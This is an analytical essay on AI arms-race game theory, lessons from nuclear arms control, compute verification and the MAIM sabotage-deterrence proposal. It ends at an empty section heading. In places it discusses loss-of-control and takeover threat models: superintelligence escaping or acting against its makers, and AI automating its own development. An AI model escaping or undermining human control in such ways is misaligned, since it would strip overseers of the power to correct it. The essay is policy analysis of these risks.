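*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that choose at each stage, as their knowledge grows, whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait and learn how to use it more safely. The model assumes that each state would rather lose than suffer a shared disaster. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the trailing state is not far behind, it will cut corners to gamble on overtaking the leader. In that case, the world becomes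 safer if the trailing state catches up.

In the model, safety research can also backfire. In the two-state assurance game, the chance of disaster is 20% if both states race and 15% if only one does. If the states trust each other, both can hold back. But if researchers then halve both figures, racing alone yields 17.5, so each state is tempted to break the agreement. If both do, the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%, although the technology is twice as safe. Economists call this risk compensation. It is a reason to agree on limits before announcing that superintelligence has become safer, but hardly a reason not to make it safer.

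### When states can choose to stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman ask whether states should race to build superintelligence at all. They assume that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care most about their own survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, racing threatens a state's survival in three ways.

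- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished.
- A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it.
- Even a system under control would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that states face an assurance game. In its example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. Read in the usual way, the payoff table also gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other state does. The paper's argument works only if those last two numbers are swapped. With that correction, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival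 will, so verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

The paper also describes a case in which a state would race despite the danger. In this case, the United States believes there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races because racing carries the smaller risk. An inspection regime that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

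I find the argument persuasive as a reply to people who want to race for national survival, because it uses their own premises. It is less persuasive as a prediction. A decisive military advantage makes winning more valuable as well as more dangerous, and whether states race depends on which effect is larger. The third danger also falls mainly on citizens. A president or party leader who expected to be one of the few in charge might see it as a benefit.

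Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military projects from civilian ones and when the technology is not yet part of ordinary economic life. They think superintelligence meets both conditions until someone builds it. Their view was more plausible in 2024, before general-purpose models did so much of AI companies' own engineering. A project to build superintelligence may now look much like work on the next commercial release.

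Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that separates the two games. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added risk. A country that develops at normal speed against an accelerating rival has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

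(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in an assurance game when the cost is larger than the expression on the left. For example, if accelerating would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, the dilemma holds for any shared cost below 30.

In a version of the RAND model that runs over several rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns on AI while they wait. The more likely AGI is to arrive in a given round, the more its prize and danger matter relative to those returns. A warning that superintelligence is close would therefore make cooperation harder if countries thought the prize outweighed the danger, and easier if they thought the reverse. But the model assumes that one of the countries will certainly build AGI, so it can justify at most a slower race.

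*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. Four "worlds" are possible, depending on how much each state fears a catastrophe. In the first, both states race, and in the second, both pause. In the third, they pause only if they trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking.

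According to their formulas, if the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause becomes stable once both regard a catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while the other raced only if it regarded a catastrophe as about nine times as bad as winning is good. If greater capability is less certain to bring victory, the threshold for a mutual pause falls to about 0.8.

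When one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds for accepting a mutual pause. If the leader would win 73% of the time on equal terms, its threshold is only 0.4, while the trailing state's is 2.8 because it has more to gain from a gamble. On this model, the government in second place most needs convincing of the danger, and an American law or speech may not be the best way to convince it.

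Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and AI summits as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked. A more basic problem is that a state that "pauses" in their model can still win the race, and if it wins, it does so safely. The model is therefore closer to a choice between careful and careless development than to a choice about whether to build superintelligence at all, and it probably makes a lasting ban look easier than it would be.

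Two other models suggest ways out of a race. In Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, risks such as misuse and loss of control accumulate during the race, which could create conditions for cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the stronger state shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, because each state would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes.

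### Firms, politicians and disagreement about the danger

Most of these models treat a country as a single player with one set of interests, but the companies that build AI have their own interests. A company's owners would collect much of the prize, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company might therefore race at a level of risk that would make a government stop. Two governments that agreed to hold back would still have to stop their own companies. They could do this by law, but in the models companies stop automatically when their governments do. Abraham and colleagues assume that firms follow national strategy, and acknowledge that real races among states, firms and researchers overlap.

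Domestic politics can pull a government away from the national interest. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential election cycle, which rewards short-term decisions. Leaders also have personal interests. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* observed that fast progress might decide whether an ageing person dies or lives more or less for ever. The post's writer thought that government leaders were not yet considering this, though the heads of AI companies might be.

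Most of the models assume that both states see the same risks. For a WMD label, disagreement about the danger is the most important thing they omit. Suppose Washington puts the chances of disaster at 20% and 15%, as in the assurance game above, while Beijing puts them at 5% and 3%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects Beijing to race, it does better to race too, losing 200 instead of 235. A warning that convinced only Washington would therefore not stop either state from racing.

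If Washington's estimates of the chance of disaster rose to 30% with both governments racing and 20% with only Beijing racing, Washington would hold back. That would lower the risk by its own estimate, but the only government still racing would be the one that took the danger less seriously.

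## What nuclear arms control limited and what it did not

Nuclear history is a record of what rival governments did with a technology they knew could destroy them, whereas the numbers in game-theory models are invented. Governments were much better at keeping nuclear weapons from new states than at limiting the states that already had them. Supporters of weapons-style controls on superintelligence cite the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years after Hiroshima, while sceptics cite the fact that two of those states built tens of thousands of them.

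| Year | Nuclear warheads | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Fewer than 20 | 1 |
| 1949 | More than 100 | 2 |
| 1959 | More than 10,000 | 3 |
| 1986 | About 70,300 | 7 |
| Early 2026 | About 12,200 | 9 |

The warhead figures up to 1959 come from Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), and the later ones from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which they have since updated. The 1986 count of states includes Israel and South Africa, which had built bombs in secret.

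### The Baruch Plan

Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons began before the first bomb was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but it mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

Governments put the atomic bomb in a special category within six months of Hiroshima. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly set it up the next month and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and any others capable of mass destruction. The "mass destruction"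 label did not visibly slow the nuclear build-up. Eleven years after the UN adopted its 1948 definition of a weapon of mass destruction, there were more than 10,000 nuclear warheads. That doesn't mean the label sped up the build-up, since both superpowers' programmes were already under way.

The most detailed plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants. The committee assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. Its report of March 1946 proposed that a UN authority own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and have a monopoly on any work that could lead to a bomb. States could still run power stations and do peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no country would start the next arms race far ahead.

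The plan relied partly on the authority supplying states with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a weapon, but no such fuel is possible. An AI agreement that let everyone use a "safe" kind of model would have a similar weakness if researchers later found a way to make those models dangerous.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promised swift punishment for violators and left mining and refining to private industry. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed a Soviet plan that started with disarmament instead. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time, and each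 state would punish its own violators.

In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had paused its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded by testing a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952.

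### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were at work and any of them might have been enough.

One problem with the Baruch Plan was the American head start. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet science had progressed or how much uranium the Soviets had. The plan asked the Soviets to reveal both at the beginning, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers until later. Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan.

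Sovereignty and secrecy made the problem worse. American inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union to be sure that it had no hidden programme. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, and Soviet officials had reason to fear that a list of their atomic sites would also serve as a list of targets. The Americans had secrets too, including how few bombs they had. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their state's existence.

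The American and Soviet governments also trusted each other less every month, as they quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran and the Americans discovered Soviet spies in their atomic programme. The Soviets expected the United States to control any UN authority in practice, because American allies dominated the organisation. Stalin had in any case been fully committed to building a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

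American officials might have tried harder if they had expected to lose their monopoly soon. In September 1944 the government's two top science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many others thought it would take much longer. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. It would be easy to underestimate competitors in AI too, where Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind.

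By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, so the episode can't show how a sincere offer would have fared. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. They also warn that this was a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

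### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. This prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate tacitly. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

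The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 after failing to agree on the Baruch Plan in 1946. A 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, summarised by Hatz, compares the two and concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither had such a lead to protect, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. The treaty also required much less of them, since they could keep their arsenals and only had to promise to negotiate about them.

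McNamara's list is a rough test of how well the treaty worked. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built a handful and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany have never had one. Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't on the list, now have the bomb. This is a much better result than most people expected at the time, but the treaty is not the only reason for it. Germany and Japan were under American military protection, and bombs are expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

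Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) long concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to sign it. An AI agreement that allowed inspections only at registered data centres would have the same gap.

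### The superpower treaties and New START

The promise to negotiate about existing arsenals took much longer to have any effect. The first major superpower agreements, in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and the world total kept rising for another 14 years. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles, and the 1991 START treaty required deep cuts in long-range ones.

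The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control for it. Treaties helped to organise and verify the cuts, but the main reason for such large arsenals had already disappeared when the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two biggest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russian officials said they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kingston Reif, an analyst quoted in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*,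 warned that without a treaty either side might "plan for the worst" or deploy more weapons to show resolve.

No surge was visible in the first months after the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated Russia's usable stockpile at 4,400 warheads that spring, up slightly from a year earlier. But their estimate came too soon to show much, and Russia's programme for replacing its Soviet-era weapons is badly delayed, so some of the restraint may be involuntary. The loss of information is more certain. The treaty had obliged both countries to declare their deployed forces, but they stopped publishing the figures in 2023 and now have no obligation to resume.

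Worldwide, the number of warheads available for military use is rising. *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than the estimate a year before. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. China, which New START never covered, has about 620 warheads and is building more. A workshop at the Center for Global Security Research (2025) described a "near complete demise of arms control" and rising concern that the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty could collapse.

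### Which of the two records matters

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small states resembles non-proliferation, for which the nuclear record is fairly encouraging. But a policy to stop anyone from building superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China above all. The relevant precedent for that is how the superpowers limited their own nuclear weapons, and they did very little until they had built about 70,000.

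Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody has superintelligence yet, so the United States and China are like the many countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having a bomb. States are more willing to forgo a weapon than to give up one they already have, and Sweden dropped its plans for a bomb even after doing serious work towards one. This is a strong reason to negotiate early. However, a superpower protected many of those countries, and none of them led the world in nuclear technology. Nobody could offer the United States or China such protection against the other.

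A ban on superintelligence would also have less room for failure than nuclear arms control. The nuclear regime has survived the arrival of new nuclear states, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, a single failure of the ban might be irreversible.

The superpower treaties are a closer precedent for a negotiated slowdown, in which those in the lead accept limits but keep going. The risk is that engineers work around the limits, as they did after the 1972 agreements. Those agreements limited launchers because satellites could count them, and engineers responded by making each launcher more destructive. A cap on training compute would also limit something countable, and researchers would learn to get more capability out of each chip.

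Zaidi and Dafoe give another reason why ceilings may be harder to agree on for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

The explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues is an even bigger problem for a ban. If the superpowers could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other, they became vulnerable by building the weapons. Two states that negotiated only after building equally powerful superintelligences would be too late for a ban. They would need to feel vulnerable earlier, either because they feared losing control of the AI or because each could sabotage the other's project. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until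 the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean.

### Chips, training runs and private firms

The best-known part of the nuclear analogy compares chips to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero accept this comparison in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), though they are mostly critical of the analogy. They note that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

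The main difference is that the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year as training becomes more efficient. For decades, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Chips also give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

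In other respects, chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Many countries have uranium deposits, but hardly any can make advanced chips. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, whereas AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If members of an agreement stopped the supply of new chips, the advantage of a country that had hidden some would shrink.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. American aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive debris. Training an AI model produces no such debris, and its electricity use may reveal the size of the project but not what the model can do. A government might learn that a rival had superintelligence only when the rival chose to announce it or use it, so both would be more likely to race based on guesses about each other's progress.

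Nuclear arsenals belong to states, while most advanced AI belongs to companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They treat private ownership as an obstacle, because controls have to reach more people and investors have a strong incentive to find loopholes. But private ownership also helps, because a government can order its own companies to stop without waiting for a foreign rival to agree, and inspectors could enter a commercial data centre with fewer objections than a missile base. These advantages would shrink if governments took over the leading laboratories, as they might after deciding that superintelligence was a weapon.

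Peaceful uses of AI are also harder to separate from dangerous ones. Countries that gave up the bomb could still have reactors, and Klyman and Piliero explain that reactor fuel needs neither bomb-grade enrichment nor plutonium separation. The line between allowed and forbidden work was therefore fairly clear. AI has no comparable line between helpful and harmful systems, since a system that designs medicines may also be able to design nerve agents.

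Many writers add that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The bombing convinced governments that the danger was real, whereas experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control. But Hiroshima also made Stalin speed up the Soviet programme and led Britain to restart its own. A disaster that showed AI's power could have the same effect, especially if it looked like a successful attack rather than an accident. There may also never be a single clear disaster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger to a nuclear winter, in which harm spreads through connected systems in uncertain ways, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

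### What inspectors could measure

Nuclear verification worked best when inspectors could settle a question with a physical measurement. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, so nobody had to open them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside a trained model, but they can't yet convince all experts that it won't do something harmful.

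This is a serious objection to a treaty that permits safe models and bans dangerous ones. It has less force against a limit on computing power, because inspectors would only need to establish that nobody had exceeded the limit in a training run, not predict how any model would behave. Mauricio Baker made a similar case in 2023 after studying the successes and failures of nuclear inspections. By Hatz's account, Baker thinks governments could make verifying AI agreements no harder than the verification they have already handled with nuclear weapons, if they concentrate on things like chips and prepare the technology and institutions in advance.

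Baker's argument is persuasive for large training runs that use today's methods. It is weaker for small runs and for research, where there may be nothing physical to count. It also depends on developing inspection equipment in advance. The neutron detector was useful because scientists had developed it for a particular treaty. Governments that start designing equipment after a crisis may have no time to test it.

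Even a reliable measurement might reveal too much. A data centre that trains commercial models may also hold company secrets or do military work, so each government would worry about what foreign inspectors could learn there. The same problem defeated the Baruch Plan. The solution would be a device that confirms how much computing a training run used without revealing anything about the model, much as the neutron detector identified a missile without exposing the design of its warheads.

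### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear fission's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has no input that a few suppliers can withhold as they can enriched uranium. And AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. An older AI model doesn't change a country's position the way even one crude nuclear weapon does.

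Their first reason is convincing about AI as a whole, because hospitals, banks and armies could not run on a technology regulated like plutonium. But the proposals in dispute would restrict only the largest training runs, and perhaps some research. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, points out that different kinds of AI may suit different governance models. A structure like the nuclear one may fit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. Frontier AI meets the last two conditions for now, but experts disagree about whether it meets the first.

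Horowitz and Kahn point to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese firms to learn to make their own. That is good evidence against relying on export controls for long. It is weaker evidence against an agreement that China had joined, because the Chinese government would then be helping to count the chips. Even the nuclear suppliers' system works only because states with the technology cooperate. Their argument about efficiency is harder to answer, because better algorithms would weaken a chip-based agreement no matter who signed it.

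In their third reason, Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. People who want a ban think this exception is the whole issue. But it doesn't make a ban easier to agree on, because a technology that put its first owner permanently ahead would also be the hardest to give up.

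Some writers recommend learning from organisations such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that people will go on using, instead of creating an AI version of nuclear law. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner suggests that societies use the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, to strengthen their defences. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on conduct, like the agreement that American and Soviet ships would not manoeuvre dangerously near each other.

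These suggestions suit current AI and would not alarm defence ministries, but they do much less about loss of control. A promise to use a system responsibly does little if the system doesn't do what its user wants, and a society can't use an adaptation buffer against a superintelligence that acts before anyone else has built one. The drug regulator is the most promising model on the list because it can keep a product off the market until the maker shows it is safe. That would be a strict rule for superintelligence, but a national regulator could impose it in only one country.

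### What the analogy is good for

Hatz asked whether the nuclear analogy is worth using when AI and nuclear technology are so different. The review covers 43 English-language studies that made recommendations about AI, found by searching academic databases and the web. They fall into four problem areas: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

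Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. Researchers can use concepts such as deterrence to describe both how AI resembles nuclear weapons and how it differs. The comparison also shows what to avoid. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against any proposal that would make one country's lead permanent. Finally, the comparison makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious officials once considered giving an international body a monopoly on the world's most dangerous technology.

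The method probably favours this conclusion. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and people who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to study it in detail. The finding is also about researchers, and the review doesn't test how officials respond. A minister may see the Manhattan Project as a plan to follow, even if scholars see it as a warning.

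### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA is the nuclear institution that people most often want to copy. OpenAI's leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN secretary-general António Guterres have all called for a similar agency for AI. The model appeals to them because countries get help with peaceful uses in return for letting inspectors in. Critics cited in Hatz's review doubt that it would work for AI. They point to the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software and the speed at which AI changes.

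A more basic limitation is that the IAEA has no authority over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. It checks that states without nuclear weapons don't make them, but the five let it into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. If superintelligence were regulated the same way, inspectors would check every country except those most likely to build it. Some proposals, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, avoid this by applying the same rules to all members, but the United States and China would then have to accept inspections that no nuclear power has ever had to accept from the IAEA.

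An agency would also take time to build. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where the Baruch Plan had failed, closed in 1952. The IAEA followed in 1957, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes it as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 13 years to come into force. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies can already change global security faster than states can write rules.

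## Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that expects arms control to come too late might try to stop a rival's project by force. Such an attack would be easier to defend in public if superintelligence were officially classed as a weapon of mass destruction, because bombing a company's computers would look less like aggression and more like self-defence against a weapon that could destroy the attacker's own state.

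International law distinguishes between striking an enemy who is about to attack, which may be legal, and striking to stop a rival from gaining a capability, which usually isn't. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, and calls the second kind of strike preventive. Calling an unfinished superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction wouldn't make an attack on it any less preventive, but it would help a government argue that waiting was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in a similar way without the label in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as the coercive act and sabotage as a proportionate defence against it.

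Some people who want a ban would use force only to uphold it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, said that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The institute's draft treaty also allows force against outsiders as a last resort. A more widely debated proposal relies on the threat of sabotage before any treaty exists.

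### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper's proposed controls on chips and model weights are aimed at terrorists and small states, whereas MAIM is meant to deter the American and Chinese governments from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence.

The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might start by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

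Hendrycks and his co-authors expect something like this to happen even if no one adopts it as a policy, because no superpower would let a rival gain a decisive lead. To make it less dangerous, they recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would attack, build unfortified data centres far from cities, and gradually accept inspections.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduces the argument to three premises and estimates the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

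1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, Chinese attacks delay American development by at least six months (60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the first two premises are enough for a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that the United States also gives way, which would probably make the delay much longer. All three figures are one analyst's guesses.

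James Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection casts doubt on the first premise. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not make a state highly confident that it could destroy a rival's well-hidden nuclear forces in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, defenders can use decoys, and nobody could test such an attack in real conditions. If China kept its deterrent, it would have much less reason to attack American data centres.

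Mueller's chapter explains that this may not be enough to prevent an attack, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology and might strike to stop a superweapon that could never have worked. Mueller therefore advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate the military power of advanced AI to an insecure rival.

An American designation of superintelligence as a WMD would go against that advice. Chinese officials might not find it reassuring that private companies build America's most advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

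### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate only if a rival uses its nuclear weapons, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack while a rival is still developing superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

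In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that MAIM reliably meets any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
| A visible violation | States can see missiles coming | Rivals may hide a project or misjudge its abilities |
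| A known attacker | Usually obvious | Sabotage is often deniable |
| A response that survives a first strike | Very likely | Unclear |
| A response that works | Almost certain devastation | Developers may rebuild or move |
| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might act against its makers |
| A shared understanding of the rules | Strong | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these conditions are irrelevant. A saboteur acts first, so its forces don't need to survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who would be responsible. The first argument is fair, but the second is less convincing. A government that doesn't know who damaged its data centre, or why, can't tell what it would have to stop doing, and it might blame the wrong country.

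Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Judging how close a rival is

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge when to attack. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from algorithms, new model designs and better use of data, which are harder to see. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold adds that governments would have to watch many separate laboratories, that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it, and that spying on a project is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets.

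American officials could misjudge China's progress in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design and do nothing.

Even a good intelligence agency could raise many false alarms if few suspicious projects were really trying to build superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are, and that the agency detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless projects. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if a government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. A government might therefore need far more evidence than a suspicious data centre before it used force.

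Fear of the other side's mistakes makes this worse. A government that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility through inspections and regular talks. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but the inspections are hard to start. MIRI's essay points out that a government would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but would need inspections to know when the threat was justified.

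The red line raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. MIRI objects in its essay that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI agents already do much of the engineering at leading companies, so a foreign spy agency would have to work out when the remaining human work had stopped mattering.

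Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is. However, a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a company that improves its research tools every month may cross a rival's threshold without intending to, and its government may not notice.

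### Repairable damage and escalation

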